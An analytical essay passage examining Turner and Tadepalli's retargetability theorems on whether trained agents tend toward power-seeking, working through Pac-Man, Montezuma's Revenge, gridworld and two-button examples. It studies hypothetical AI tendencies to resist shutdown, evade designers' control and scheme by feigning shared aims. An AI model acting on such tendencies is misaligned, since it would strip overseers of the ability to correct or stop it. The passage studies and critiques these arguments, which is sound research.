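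Utility functions are different, because their settings are not bare labels. Six labels can be reshuffled in 720 ways, but three endings can be rearranged in only six, and only those six can act on the arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. This makes retargetability harder to achieve. Suppose a rule favours the ghost when the ghost, cherry and apple have 10, 5 and 0, or 0, 10 and 5, and favours fruit at the other four arrangements. Fruit is favoured at twice as many arrangements as the ghost, but the rule isn't 2-fold retargetable. That would require two rearrangements that each turn both ghost arrangements into fruit arrangements, with no results in common. Only the three swaps turn both into fruit arrangements, and any two swaps share a result. For instance, swapping ghost and cherry in the first arrangement gives 5, 10, 0, and so does swapping ghost and apple in the second. So for utility functions,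 the theorem's hypothesis can be strictly stronger than its conclusion.

### Where the link to survival comes from

For utility functions, we could establish retargetability without looking up every result, because joint permutation invariance links swapping two endings to swapping their utilities.

The die has no counterpart to the second exchange. The number 4 contains no entry for the ghost or the cherry, so exchanging those endings doesn't change it. Invariance would then require the ghost and the cherry to be equally likely at every number, but they aren't equally likely at 1.

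We can restore the connection by letting the numbers refer to endings. Suppose there are six endings numbered from 1 to 6, where 1 is the ghost and the others are different fruits. Pac-Man goes to the ending whose number we choose. Each number gives the same chances of death and survival as under the original numerical rule. But a reversed version is now impossible if the rule has to be invariant under joint permutation.

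To see why, let q be the chance that such a rule selects the ending we chose. The other five endings are equally likely, because we can exchange any two of them without affecting our choice, so each has a chance of (1 − q)/5. Pac-Man therefore dies with a chance of q if we choose the ghost, and with a chance of (1 − q)/5, which is at most .2, if we choose a fruit. So at least five of the six settings favour survival, whatever q is. A rule that always avoids the ending we choose, for which q is 0, favours survival at all six.

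The 5 now comes from the five fruits, so it reflects how many endings are open to a Pac-Man who stays alive. This is because the parameter has become outcome-indexed. Choosing one ending out of six amounts to giving that ending a utility of 1 and the others 0. Both versions of the die have the same table of chances for death and survival, but only this version's chances depend on how many endings each set contains. Theorem A.13 generalises this argument to utilities of any size and to options with uncertain results.

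The claim that the theory does without goals is true of Theorem 3.6, but that theorem also has no particular connection with keeping options open. The connection returns when the parameter marks out endings and the rule treats all endings alike apart from their marks, but the parameter then plays a role close to that of a goal.

An operator who knows the rule can enter 1 to kill Pac-Man or 2 to save him, so one could object that the bare die already has a goal in this sense. But the number only controls whether Pac-Man lives or dies. The operator can't use it to choose the cherry, and no numbering of the faces would tell us how many endings follow from living and how many from dying. Even if we call this a goal, the theorem can derive a tendency to die from it as easily as a tendency to live.

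### Tendencies that form a circle

Even where the theorem gives a tendency towards survival, the word "tendency" can suggest more structure than the count provides. The circular example with outcomes X, Y and Z comes from paulom, a commenter on a forum post about Turner and Tadepalli's paper. The original version uses whole numbers, and dividing them by 6 gives the probabilities above.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
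|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The tendencies of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X all have strength 2, so the cycle doesn't depend on the ties that a tendency of strength 1 allows. Because the settings are only labels, retargetability must be circular too. The table is 2-fold retargetable from Y to X, from Z to Y and from X to Z.

Felsenthal (2010) attributes the voting version to Condorcet in 1785, and notes that it can arise when different people make up the different majorities. Here the settings take the place of the voters. Setting 1 orders the outcomes Y, Z, X; setting 2 orders them Z, X, Y; and setting 3 orders them X, Y, Z.

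So an orbit-level tendency is not a ranking, because a ranking needs at least one outcome with nothing above it. Nor does it describe the preferences of any one system. Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel because one person holds all three circular preferences, but no single system has all three tendencies in the table. A system built with any one of the settings would have a consistent order and no reason to go round in circles. It would be a mistake to read "most settings favour survival over death" as what a typical system prefers, and then to combine several such statements as if they described the same system.

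paulom also objected to the notation. Turner and Tadepalli write the tendency with the sign ≥, which normally stands for a relation that can be chained: if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. paulom suggested using another sign, such as ≽. This is a mathematical version of McDermott's complaint, since a familiar symbol can lead a reader to assume a property that nobody has proved.

Turner and Tadepalli do prove a safer kind of chaining in Lemma B.1. If B tends to beat A, then anything at least as likely as B at every setting also tends to beat A. B also tends to beat anything no more likely than A at every setting. For example, if the two fruits tend to beat the ghost, then so does a larger set of endings that includes both fruits. We can't use the lemma to combine two statements that are each true only for most settings.

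### Do utilities prevent the circle?

paulom thought that the table was also invariant under joint permutation, in which case outcome-indexed parameters would give no protection. That isn't quite right. The table stays the same if we rotate the outcomes and the settings together, but not if we swap two of each. X has a 2 at setting 2. If we exchange X with Y and setting 1 with setting 2, invariance requires Y to have a 2 at setting 1, but it has a 3.

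When swaps are included, neither of two single outcomes can beat the other. Exchanging them pairs every setting that favours one with a setting that favours the other, so the counts are equal. This rules out this particular circle, but not every circle.

In a follow-up post, *Natural Abstraction* (2023), paulom constructed a circle from ordinary utilities. An agent has to choose between two actions, and the value of each action depends on which of three equally likely states the world is in. The six combinations of state and action have the utilities 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, in some order. The agent sees only a report about the state, and the post compares three reporting schemes. Under the first scheme, when the world is in state 1, the report always identifies it. When the world is in state 2, the report identifies it half the time and otherwise matches the report for state 3. The other two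 schemes rotate the roles of the states. A scheme's value is the highest expected utility the agent can get using its reports.

There are 120 ways to assign the six utilities. The first scheme is better than the second in 30 of them, worse in 28, and equally good in the other 62. Because the schemes differ only by a rotation, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first. The margins are small, and this is only one orbit. But the problem also arises outside artificial tables of numbers, because the parameter here is a utility function, all permutations of it are allowed, and the values depend only on expected utilities.

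### Adding instead of counting

paulom proposed to repair the definition by adding up values instead of counting wins. To compare A and B, we leave out the settings at which they tie, and then add up B's values over the rest of the orbit and do the same for A. B dominates A with strength n if its total is at least n times A's. In the table above, each of X, Y and Z has a total of 6, so none of them is ahead. At strength 1 the comparison can't be circular, because it amounts to comparing one total for each outcome, and a tie adds the same amount to both sides.

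The new conclusion needs a stronger hypothesis, which paulom calls scalar-retargetability. A permutation must still turn a setting that favours A into one that favours B, but B's lead must now be at least as large as A's was.

To see the difference, suppose that 1 still gives certain death, but each of the other numbers gives only a .51 chance of survival. Turner and Tadepalli's count favors survival, which is more likely than death for five of the six numbers. But the chances of survival add up to 2.55 and the chances of death to 3.45, so picking the number by rolling a fair die would kill Pac-Man more often than not. This rule is not scalar-retargetable, because swapping 1 with any other number replaces a lead of 1 for death with a lead of only .02 for survival.

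The repair changes nothing for the original die, because its chances are all 0 or 1 and adding them is the same as counting. *Natural Abstraction* notes that the original tendencies are transitive whenever all the values are 0 or 1. This also covers the theorem about optimal policies, because an option either is optimal or isn't. Circles therefore became possible only with the extension to rules like the Boltzmann chooser, whose chances can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

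If all permutations of a utility function are equally probable, dividing an outcome's total by the number of settings gives its average chance. In *Natural Abstraction*, paulom proves that when one option can match another's possible results after a relabelling, its average chance is at least as high under every probability distribution with the right symmetry. The symmetry doesn't have to include every permutation. In some cases, comparing two states may only require that swapping their utilities doesn't change how probable a utility function is.

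If a rule always selects one of the three Pac-Man endings and is invariant under joint permutation, then the ghost, the cherry and the apple each have a one-third chance when averaged over the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, because relabelling can turn any ending into any other. This holds for the maximiser, the minimiser, the rule that takes the middle number, and the Boltzmann chooser at every temperature. At a temperature of 20, the Boltzmann chooser favours fruit in all six arrangements and the maximiser in only four, but on average they meet the ghost equally often. A rule that ignores the utilities and picks an ending at random also meets the ghost equally often.

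## Training a player of Montezuma's Revenge: retargetability as a property of the training process

We could write out every rule in the examples so far and see what it does at each setting. This is rarely possible in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Nobody has a formula for the policy that a learning algorithm will produce after a week of training with a given reward function. Turner and Tadepalli meant their theorem for such cases, and their main application is to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game.

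The player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains a key, which the player needs to get out. The game is hard for learning algorithms because points are rare. The player scores by picking up an item, opening a door or finishing the level, and until then it gets no sign of progress.

The application depends on distinguishing the training process from the policy it produces. A *training process* takes a reward function and produces a policy, usually with some randomness, so the same reward function can lead to different policies. A *trained policy* is the resulting fixed rule of behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. The parameter θ is the reward function, and p(B | θ) is the probability that training with θ produces a player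 that ends up in B.

The parameter is the reward function, which is an input to the training process and not to the player. A trained policy takes only screens as input and outputs button presses, so an engineer who wants to swap two rewards has to train again. The theorem therefore compares many players, each trained with a different reward function. It doesn't describe how any one of them would respond to a change in that function.

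### One action against four

The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only "down", which takes the player down a ladder, and let B contain the other four. Suppose each first action brings a different fixed reward. There are 120 possible assignments of the five rewards to the five actions, and 24 of them give "down" the highest reward. A player that takes the best-rewarded action therefore chooses from B under 96 assignments and from A under 24, a tendency of strength 4 towards B.

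Turner and Tadepalli argue that a simple learner inherits this tendency. The learner has 100 trials and keeps an estimate of each action's reward. On most trials it takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. After each trial, it replaces its estimate for that action with the reward it received. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100. If ε is 0.1, this is about 8%, so the learner finds the best action at least 92% of the time. Swapping the reward for "down" with another action's reward then redirects the learner, so it is 4-retargetable.

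The proof allows any starting estimates and doesn't fix ε, but ε matters. Suppose ε is only .01, and the learner starts with low estimates for everything except "down". In about 37% of runs it never tries anything else. If two other actions have higher rewards than "down", it still chooses "down" about 61% of the time, because it usually hasn't tried either of them. It favours "down" whenever the reward for "down" is among the top three, which is true in 72 of the 120 settings. The tendency is now towards A, although only the amount of exploration has changed.

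A tendency over actions also needn't have anything to do with survival. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the player will die unless it goes down the ladder. A player that chooses by the reward for its first action then tends to die, by 4 to 1. If the rewards depend on what happens later in the game, most reward functions favour going down, because only a living player can reach most of the later outcomes. The first player is retargetable over actions and the second over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and also less useful. This is reasonable, since people who train a system usually care more about the result than about its first action.

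### The screen at step 1,000

Turner and Tadepalli study results by looking at what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The reward function now gives every possible screen a score, and only the final screen's score counts. Final screens that are possible only if the player has left the first room are *leave* screens, and all the other reachable ones are *stay* screens. A player that always reaches the highest-scoring screen has a tendency of strength n to end on a leave screen, where n is the number of leave screens divided by the number of stay screens, rounded down.

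Nobody has counted the screens, but there should be far more leave screens than stay screens, because leave screens show other rooms and many more combinations of score and inventory. If there were 5,100 leave screens and 200 stay screens, for example, n would be 25, the same as when living left 51 endings possible and dying left two.

Sorting players by their final screens doesn't quite separate those that leave from those that don't. A player could open a door, go out, come back and wait. Its final screen might be the same as that of a player who opened the door and never went through it, so the screen counts as a stay screen. This can only make staying look more common than it is, because every player that ends on a leave screen has left. The limited form of chaining in Lemma B.1 therefore extends the result from final screens to leaving itself.

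The result also depends on the length of the game. If the game ends before the player can fetch the key and open a door, there are no leave screens, and the player stays in the first room under every reward function.

### A random destination

One player in the paper ignores the reward function. It picks one of the reachable final screens uniformly at random and adopts a policy that reaches it. With the numbers above, this player leaves the room at least 96% of the time at every setting.

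This player chooses only its destination at random and then heads for it, like a Pac-Man who picks a random ending. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Suppose only one exact sequence of 20 actions leads to a certain screen. A player that picks one of the five actions at random at each step will produce this sequence about once in 95 trillion attempts, whereas the player in the paper ends on that screen as often as on any other.

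To do so, it has to know which screens it can reach and how to reach them. There are about 10^699 sequences of 1,000 actions, and Turner and Tadepalli note that the maximising player would amount to an exhaustive search of them. The random player needs the results of the same search, so it is just as competent as the maximiser and differs only in how it chooses where to go.

The screen that the player draws at random serves as its goal for one game, because a different draw would have sent the player somewhere else. The reward function doesn't serve as the goal, since changing it changes nothing. Someone might deny that the screen is a goal either, perhaps because no designer chose it and the player doesn't keep it, but they would still have to grant that the player is expert at reaching it. So the example supports a narrower claim than the word "random" suggests, namely that how a system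 picks an outcome matters little as long as it can bring about whichever one it picks.

### What a learner can find

Real learners have to acquire this competence through practice, and they rarely get a separate reward for every screen. Turner and Tadepalli remark that a typical reward function of that kind would look like random noise to a person, so they turn to a simpler kind, which gives a fixed value to each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. A setting is now a list of four values, and permuting it means reassigning those values among the four items.

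Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. If the player stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if training produces a player that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword. Training with the two values swapped then produces a player that leaves to get the sword.

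| Final inventory | Must the player leave? | Key worth 5, sword worth 2 | Key worth 2, sword worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | no | 5 | 2 |
| Sword | yes | 2 | 5 |
| Sword and key | yes | 7 | 7 |

The last row shows that this argument explains less than it seems to. A player that reliably got the best inventory would take both items, so it would leave both before and after the swap. It would count as retargetable only vacuously, like a rule that always sends Pac-Man to the fruit, because there are no settings to redirect. The swap matters only for a weaker learner that can fetch either item but hasn't learned to collect both. Both players tend to leave, but the stronger one does so because more items are worth more.

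The same applies to a more formal result in the appendix, which gives the maximising player a tendency of strength 3 to leave. It compares having only the key with having only the sword, only the torch or only the amulet. The proof's conclusion covers the case where all the values are positive. In that case collecting more is always better, so 3 understates the tendency.

Turner and Tadepalli exclude the setting at which every item is worth zero, which would by itself stop the training process from being retargetable. Reassigning the four zeros changes nothing, so this setting is the only one in its orbit, and a learner that never receives any reward tends to stay where it is.

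For some algorithms, every setting is like this. DQN, or deep Q-network, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned to play many Atari games. It scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge in results that Arun Nair and colleagues published the same year. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picks up the first key. If so, it receives no reward during training, whatever the items are worth. A key worth 5 and a key worth a million then produce the same player, which stays in the first room. DQN is therefore a real example of the stubborn rule, because no reassignment of the items' values can get it out of that room.

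This depends on the reward function as well as on DQN. If the reward function also gave points for each step towards the key, DQN would have something to learn from and might get further.

Go-Explore, a later algorithm, did solve the game. It records promising places it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli think it would probably explore well even if only items brought rewards, in which case changing the items' values could send it to many different parts of the temple. They didn't train any players to check this. Their claim about DQN is an inference from earlier experiments, and their claim about Go-Explore is an informed guess.

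Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, often because algorithms are impressive when they can produce many different results. Suppose a player gets a reward of 1 for being in the starting position and nothing for anything else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If we move the reward to the end of the game, most algorithms of 2022 would fail, but a good enough one would learn to finish the game. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the real world. In their view, the agents of the time posed no danger of resisting shutdown only because those agents couldn't learn such complicated behaviour.

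They also conjecture that training needn't be perfect for the tendency to appear. If a procedure gets closer to one with an orbit-level tendency the longer it runs, they expect it to acquire the tendency after some finite time, under "rather mild conditions". These conditions would have to deal with ties. A procedure that gives A and B equal chances at every setting counts as having a tendency towards B, since no setting favours A, but it could be the limit of procedures that all slightly favour A.

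### Does training put a goal into the player?

If the guess about a training process like Go-Explore's is right, the reward function fills the goal role for that process, because moving the reward changes what the trained player does. This doesn't imply that anything inside the player fills that role. Montezuma's Revenge is deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. A player that fetches the sword could be repeating a memorised sequence of button presses, like the printed list of chess moves that happens to beat one opponent. Theorem 3.6 applies to such players too.

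Memorised behaviour would not be enough for the real-world prediction to hold, because a system can't practise evading its designers' control thousands of times, as it can practise a video game. It would have to succeed at something it had never done in training, and an internal goal, together with some understanding of the world, would help explain how it could. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. Their prediction that advanced reinforcement learning will mostly produce power-seeking policies is explicitly conditional on this speculation.

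Even if training instils goals, they need not match the reward function. Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems do not, in general, aim at reward. His argument concerned methods that adjust a network directly after each stretch of play. These methods make an action more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 memo, Turner describes reward as a tool for controlling how strongly the network changes. The procedure does not require the network to have any concept of reward, let alone value it.

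One objection is that training keeps whatever gets high reward, so it should favour systems that seek reward. Turner replies that it equally favours systems that seek anything that reliably goes with reward. If a player is rewarded for reaching the sword, it is also rewarded for reaching the room where the sword is during training, or for heading towards objects shaped like the sword. Players that seek any of these things behave alike until someone moves the sword.

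Thorstad describes an experiment that showed this kind of difference. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic, because more capable systems train on a much wider range of situations. As evidence, he reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, correctly explained why hoarding keys would be a poor strategy. But a sensible answer about keys is weak evidence of how a system would act after being rewarded for opening chests. The point about wider training is stronger, because an agent that had also practised in places with too many keys would probably have learned not to hoard them.

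None of this affects the swap argument within the game, which requires that training with a valuable sword produces a player that gets the sword, whatever the player is aiming at. But in new surroundings, we can no longer infer from the reward function which outcomes the player will bring about, and permuting the rewards may not permute the outcomes. A proof about that case has to assume something about what the player has learned.

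Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system could come to seek reward for its own sake. One reason is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could reinforce thoughts about it. He still doesn't expect this to happen spontaneously, and he maintains that it doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

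### Turner's later assessments

Turner's opinion of the theorems has changed along with his opinion of reward. When he announced the paper online, after the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had accepted it, he called the results informative about decision-makers that "care about things", meaning systems that decide on the basis of, for instance, how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. He had been reluctant to publicise the paper because he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided and feared that it would encourage them. But he also thought that, unlike the earlier paper on optimal policies, it might apply to realistic training.

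By 2024 he was harsher. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". In a footnote that mentions both papers, he adds, "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments."

The footnote belongs to a discussion of schemers, AI systems that pretend to share their designers' aims while pursuing others. Some researchers argue that training will probably produce schemers because more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training. Turner answers with an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost all the functions that give the right answers for those 992 do very badly on the rest, yet the network learned to add pairs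 it hadn't seen. So we can't predict what training will produce by counting the functions that fit the data.

Theorem 3.6 doesn't make quite this mistake, because it counts reward functions and its hypothesis already concerns what training produces with each of them. If a training process favours some kinds of network over others, that affects whether it is retargetable. The criticism does apply to anyone who argues directly from the number of outcomes without checking that the training process is retargetable. For example, leave screens outnumber stay screens whichever algorithm is used, but DQN stays in the room.

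Turner's two statements are compatible. The earlier one is about what to expect of systems that care about things. In the later one, he denies that reinforcement learning is by itself a reason to think a trained system cares about its reward. But the earlier statement brings back some of the language that the core theorem avoided. Caring, as Turner explains it, doesn't require feelings, but it does require the trained system's choices to depend on which outcomes they lead to. Something inside the player must therefore play the role of a goal, whereas Theorem 3.6 requires nothing of the player's internals.

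The memo doesn't deny that training could produce such systems. It disputes the claim that schemers will emerge from training on large amounts of text followed by light tuning with human feedback, and it sets aside training that deliberately aims at autonomy. A commenter asked about a case in which developers reward a system for outcomes in a rich environment for an extremely long time, until it learns to pursue specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this might well be dangerous. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he replied, but he didn't find it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

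## A small gridworld: how the choice of parameter creates or removes the tendency

Valuing the items a player holds, as in one of the Montezuma's Revenge examples, is closer to real practice than scoring every screen separately, since nobody writes down a number for each of a trillion states. Pac-Man earns points for eating pellets, and an engineer might reward a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Turner calls such rewards *featurised*. They depend on a few measurable features of a state, and in the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A permutation then moves weights between features, as it did with the values of the four items.

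Turner worked through some grids small enough to draw and found that the choice of features can make the tendency stronger or weaker, or remove it.

### Shapes and coordinates

The first grid has six squares, and the agent starts in the middle. It can move left to a blank square and then to a triangle, or right to another blank square and then to either a circle or a star. It can stop on any square, and it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the square where it stops matters. There are two places to stop on the left and three on the right.

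If every square has its own reward, we can swap the two left squares with two of the right ones. The theorem then guarantees only that going right is at least as good in half of each orbit. (If all the rewards differ, the highest of the five is on the right in three-fifths of the arrangements.)

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape, and a blank square is worth 0. If the three weights are 10, 5 and 1, the triangle has the 10 in two of the six arrangements, and in the other four the agent goes right to the circle or the star. The guarantee has risen from a half to two-thirds, although the grid and the agent's rule are the same as before. If all three weights are negative, the agent stops on a blank square, which can be on either side. Every arrangement is then a tie, so the two-thirds means only that going right is at least as good as going left.

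Other features remove the tendency. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ways to end up alive and one way to end up dead. With a separate reward for each, the arrangements of rewards that favour survival could outnumber those that favour death by 1,000 to 1. But if the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are just two weights, which can be arranged in two ways, one favouring survival and the other death.

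Turner gives a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to the features. Swapping the states and then reading off the features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their labels. The shapes meet this condition. If we start with the triangle's square, swap it with the circle's, and read off the shape, we get "circle". If we read off "triangle" first and then swap the two labels, we also get "circle".

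A reward based on coordinates can also meet the condition. Suppose the start is at (0, 0) and each square's reward is one weight times its horizontal position plus another times its vertical position. If going up leads only to (0, 1) and going right makes (1, 0) available, then swapping the two weights turns any setting that favours up into one that favours right. Right is therefore at least as good as up in at least half of each orbit.

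In another of Turner's grids, going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). No permutation of the features turns the left options into the right ones, even though the two sides look like mirror images. Exchanging the coordinates turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), which isn't in the grid, and leaves (−1, −1) unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a tendency, and a few parameter settings show that there isn't one.

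| Weights (horizontal, vertical) | Best reward on the left | Best reward on the right | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 2 | −1 | left |
| −1, −2 | 3 | −1 | left |
| −2, −1 | 3 | −2 | left |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 3 | right |
| 2, 1 | −2 | 3 | right |

The second and third rows form one orbit, and both favour left. The last two rows form another, and both favour right. A tendency has to hold in every orbit, so there is no tendency in either direction. If each square had its own reward instead, we could swap every left square with its counterpart on the right, and every orbit would split evenly between left and right.

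Turner applied the same analysis to the strategy game StarCraft II, in a thought experiment where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources a player holds at the end. He expects training to produce a player that gathers resources if any weight is positive. If every weight is negative, the player should learn to throw its resources away, and whether it then loses doesn't affect its reward. Permuting the weights doesn't change their signs, so rearranging an all-negative list can't produce a player that gathers resources.

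One reader objected that a player with a large stock to get rid of might first cripple its opponent, so that nobody could interfere. Turner agreed that this could happen in some games, but not in normal StarCraft II, where the starting stock is small. He also conceded that we could have reached the conclusions of this part of the analysis without the theory. That seems right, since they depend on whether resources in StarCraft II help the player get what the weights reward, and we need to know the game to judge that.

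### Acts and their results

In all these examples the numbers apply to situations the agent can reach, but they could also apply to what the agent does along the way. Turner compared three kinds of parameter that differ in this respect, and a machine with two buttons is enough to show how.

An agent presses A or B, and then presses A or B again. If it presses A first, it dies and the screen stays dark. If it presses B first, it survives and the screen turns white, and the second press turns the screen red or green. In the mathematical model, the agent still takes an action at every step after death, but these actions have no effect.

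| First press | Second press | Screen after each press |
|---|---|---|
| A (death) | A | dark, dark |
| A (death) | B | dark, dark |
| B (survival) | A | white, red |
| B (survival) | B | white, green |

An *action-observation history* records both the presses and the screens. Two of the four possible histories include death and two include survival. There are 24 ways to rank the four by utility without ties. A death history ranks highest in 12 of them and a survival history in the other 12, so a maximiser has no tendency towards death or survival.

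An *observation history* records only the screens. The two death rows have the same screens, so they now count as one history, while survival still allows two. Three different numbers can be assigned to these histories in six ways, of which four favour survival and two favour death, the same count as for the ghost and the two fruits.

A third option is to give rewards to states, as in the theorem about optimal policies. Over an unlimited future, the average reward then depends only on the final screen. With two presses this changes nothing, because one ending is still dark and the other two are not. It matters when the agent can keep pressing, with each further press turning a living agent's screen red or green. The table below compares the number of possibilities for survival with the number for death and, if the utilities all differ, gives the ratio of arrangements that favour each.

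| Presses after the first | Actions and observations | Observations only | Final screen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 4 : 4 | 4 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 : 1,024 | 1,024 : 1 | 2 : 1 |

Turner describes the tendency as nonexistent in the first case, strong in the second and moderate in the third. In his own example, an agent flips one pixel on a four-pixel screen at each of 50 steps, and dies if it flips a particular pixel first. About 3 × 10^29 observation histories are possible if the agent survives, and one if it dies. For state rewards, Turner gives the ratio as 16 to 1, since four pixels can show 16 patterns. But an agent that flips exactly one pixel at each step can reach only half of these patterns after a fixed number of steps, so the ratio should be 8 to 1, which doesn't change his ordering of the three cases.

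The maximiser whose utilities cover actions as well as observations is in one sense the easiest of the three to redirect, because for any sequence of presses, some setting makes that sequence best. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the theorem about optimal policies, had used this fact to argue that maximising utility need not involve anything like pursuing a goal. Any policy is optimal if we give a utility of 1 to the actions it would take and 0 to all others, even the policy of a robot that only twitches.

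The tendency appears when every setting has to give the same number to everything an agent might do while dead, so redirectability alone doesn't produce it. Turner concluded that the tendency comes from caring about observations or states of the world, and Turner and Tadepalli introduce their results about outcomes with the remark that "many decisions are made consequentially", meaning on the basis of their outcomes. To get a tendency to survive in the button example, we have to assume that behaviour varies with what happens and not with which buttons the agent presses. The proof doesn't establish this assumption; we make it when we choose what the parameter assigns numbers to, much as we did when choosing between rewards for first actions and rewards for final screens in Montezuma's Revenge.

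The choice of parameter also determines what the permutations rearrange. Suppose we allow only utilities that don't depend on the buttons, so that both death rows get the same number. With the numbers 10, 5 and 0, there are six such utilities. If we permute the three observation histories, all six form a single orbit, in which four favour survival and two favour death. But we could instead permute the four rows of the table and discard any result that gives the two death rows different numbers. If a utility has 10 in both death rows, we can then only swap the 5 and the 0 in the survival rows. Its orbit has two members, both of which favour death, so there is no tendency to survive. The allowed utilities, the agent's rule and the machine are the same in both versions.

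An experiment with chess programs shows a similar contrast in practice. Such a program usually looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and assumes that its opponent will steer towards the lowest scores. Experimenters replaced the scores with random numbers and had versions of a program play each other. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few, so a deep search favours positions in which the program has many moves and its opponent has few, which is also good chess. A program that looks only one move ahead with random scores picks a random move. The scores are random in both cases, but a deep search applies them to positions several moves away, so the number of ways to reach those positions affects the choice.

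### When actions leave traces

The line between acts and results is not always clear, because acts can leave traces. Suppose we add a device to the environment that records every action, and include its log in the description of each state. A reward function over states can then assign different rewards to a dead agent's different actions, and the tendency disappears again. One critic found this hard to accept, since the log could be a tiny part of a very large world.

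Turner replied that the log would be very strange, because it would have to keep recording the agent's choices after an explosion had destroyed the agent, which an ordinary security camera could not do. The critic suggested imagining the agent in a sealed box, still making choices that affect nothing outside, with a log that can detect them. This seems a fair answer, since the agent in the box has lost nearly all its influence but can still leave different records.

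Turner accepts a similar conclusion about some worlds without a special log. If the agent can observe everything and the world's dynamics are reversible, each action history leads to a distinct state, so rewards for states have the same problem as utilities over action histories. He thinks the tendency should still exist in practice, because the objectives people want to give a machine usually don't depend on such records. That may well be true, but it depends on people's objectives and doesn't follow from the environment's structure alone.

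### Which permutations are plausible

If we restrict which objectives count, a permutation may produce an objective outside the restricted set, as happened when Pac-Man's designers couldn't tell cherries from apples. The second condition for n-fold retargetability, the *closure condition*, rules this out by requiring that permuted settings be allowed. Turner reads "allowed" as plausible, so each of the n permutations must turn a plausible objective that favours the smaller set into another plausible one.

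Settings that favour the larger set need no plausible counterparts, so adding them to the list can't break closure and may supply a missing counterpart. But each additional plausible setting that favours the smaller set needs n plausible counterparts.

With a separate reward for every state, closure is hard to believe. Pac-Man's designers can describe "ten points per pellet" in one line of code. A typical permutation of the resulting scores would give a high score to one screen and a low score to an almost identical one, without any rule connecting them. If a world has a trillion states with different rewards, picking out one arrangement takes about 38 trillion bits, or nearly five terabytes. Hardly any of these arrangements is something a designer would write. (Whether a system could easily have ended up with permuted values in some other way is a separate question.)

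The tendency may survive when simple objectives get more weight, but counting permutations doesn't show that it does. A defender of the theorems once suggested that it would, because each objective that leads to shutdown has n permuted versions that lead to survival, each only slightly longer to describe. But describing one of these versions also requires specifying which of the n it is. With 1,024 versions, this takes 10 extra bits. If each bit halves an objective's probability, each version is 1,024 times less probable than the original, and all of them together are only as probable as the original. The description may also need to include much of the environment to identify the permutations that work, which would make the versions even less probable. The defender withdrew the argument.

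Featurised rewards make closure much more believable. A designer who can value a sword at 5 and a key at 2 can just as easily swap the two values. Turner thinks our ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. This seems reasonable for the values of similar items.

The closure assumption is less convincing if one of the features is there for safety. Suppose a designer gives 100 points for obeying a shutdown command and 5 for each key. Swapping the weights gives the agent 100 points for each key and 5 for obeying. This objective is easy to write down, but no careful designer would choose it. If we exclude it as implausible, closure can fail, and then the theorem gives us no reason to expect the agent to resist shutdown.

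Turner considers a more extreme case, in which the agent sees a green pixel if and only if it has sought power, and we know that its utility is zero whenever the pixel appears. He grants that knowing this would be a reason not to expect power-seeking, but thinks relying on such knowledge would be risky, because people often don't know what an objective will lead to. This is a good reason for caution, but it is a different argument from the count because it concerns how likely designers are to make mistakes.

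### Is "utility function" only decorative?

After stating the closure condition for any set of plausible objectives, Turner remarks that "utility function" is technically "decorative" by this point, because it just stands for whatever parameter redirects the process that produces the policy. This describes the proof correctly, as the die example showed.

The two-button machine also partly supports the remark. A utility function can assign numbers to action-observation histories or to observation histories alone, but only the second kind gives a tendency to survive. Since both are called utility functions, the name can't explain the difference. If we followed McDermott's advice and called the parameter G0034, every count in this example would stay the same.

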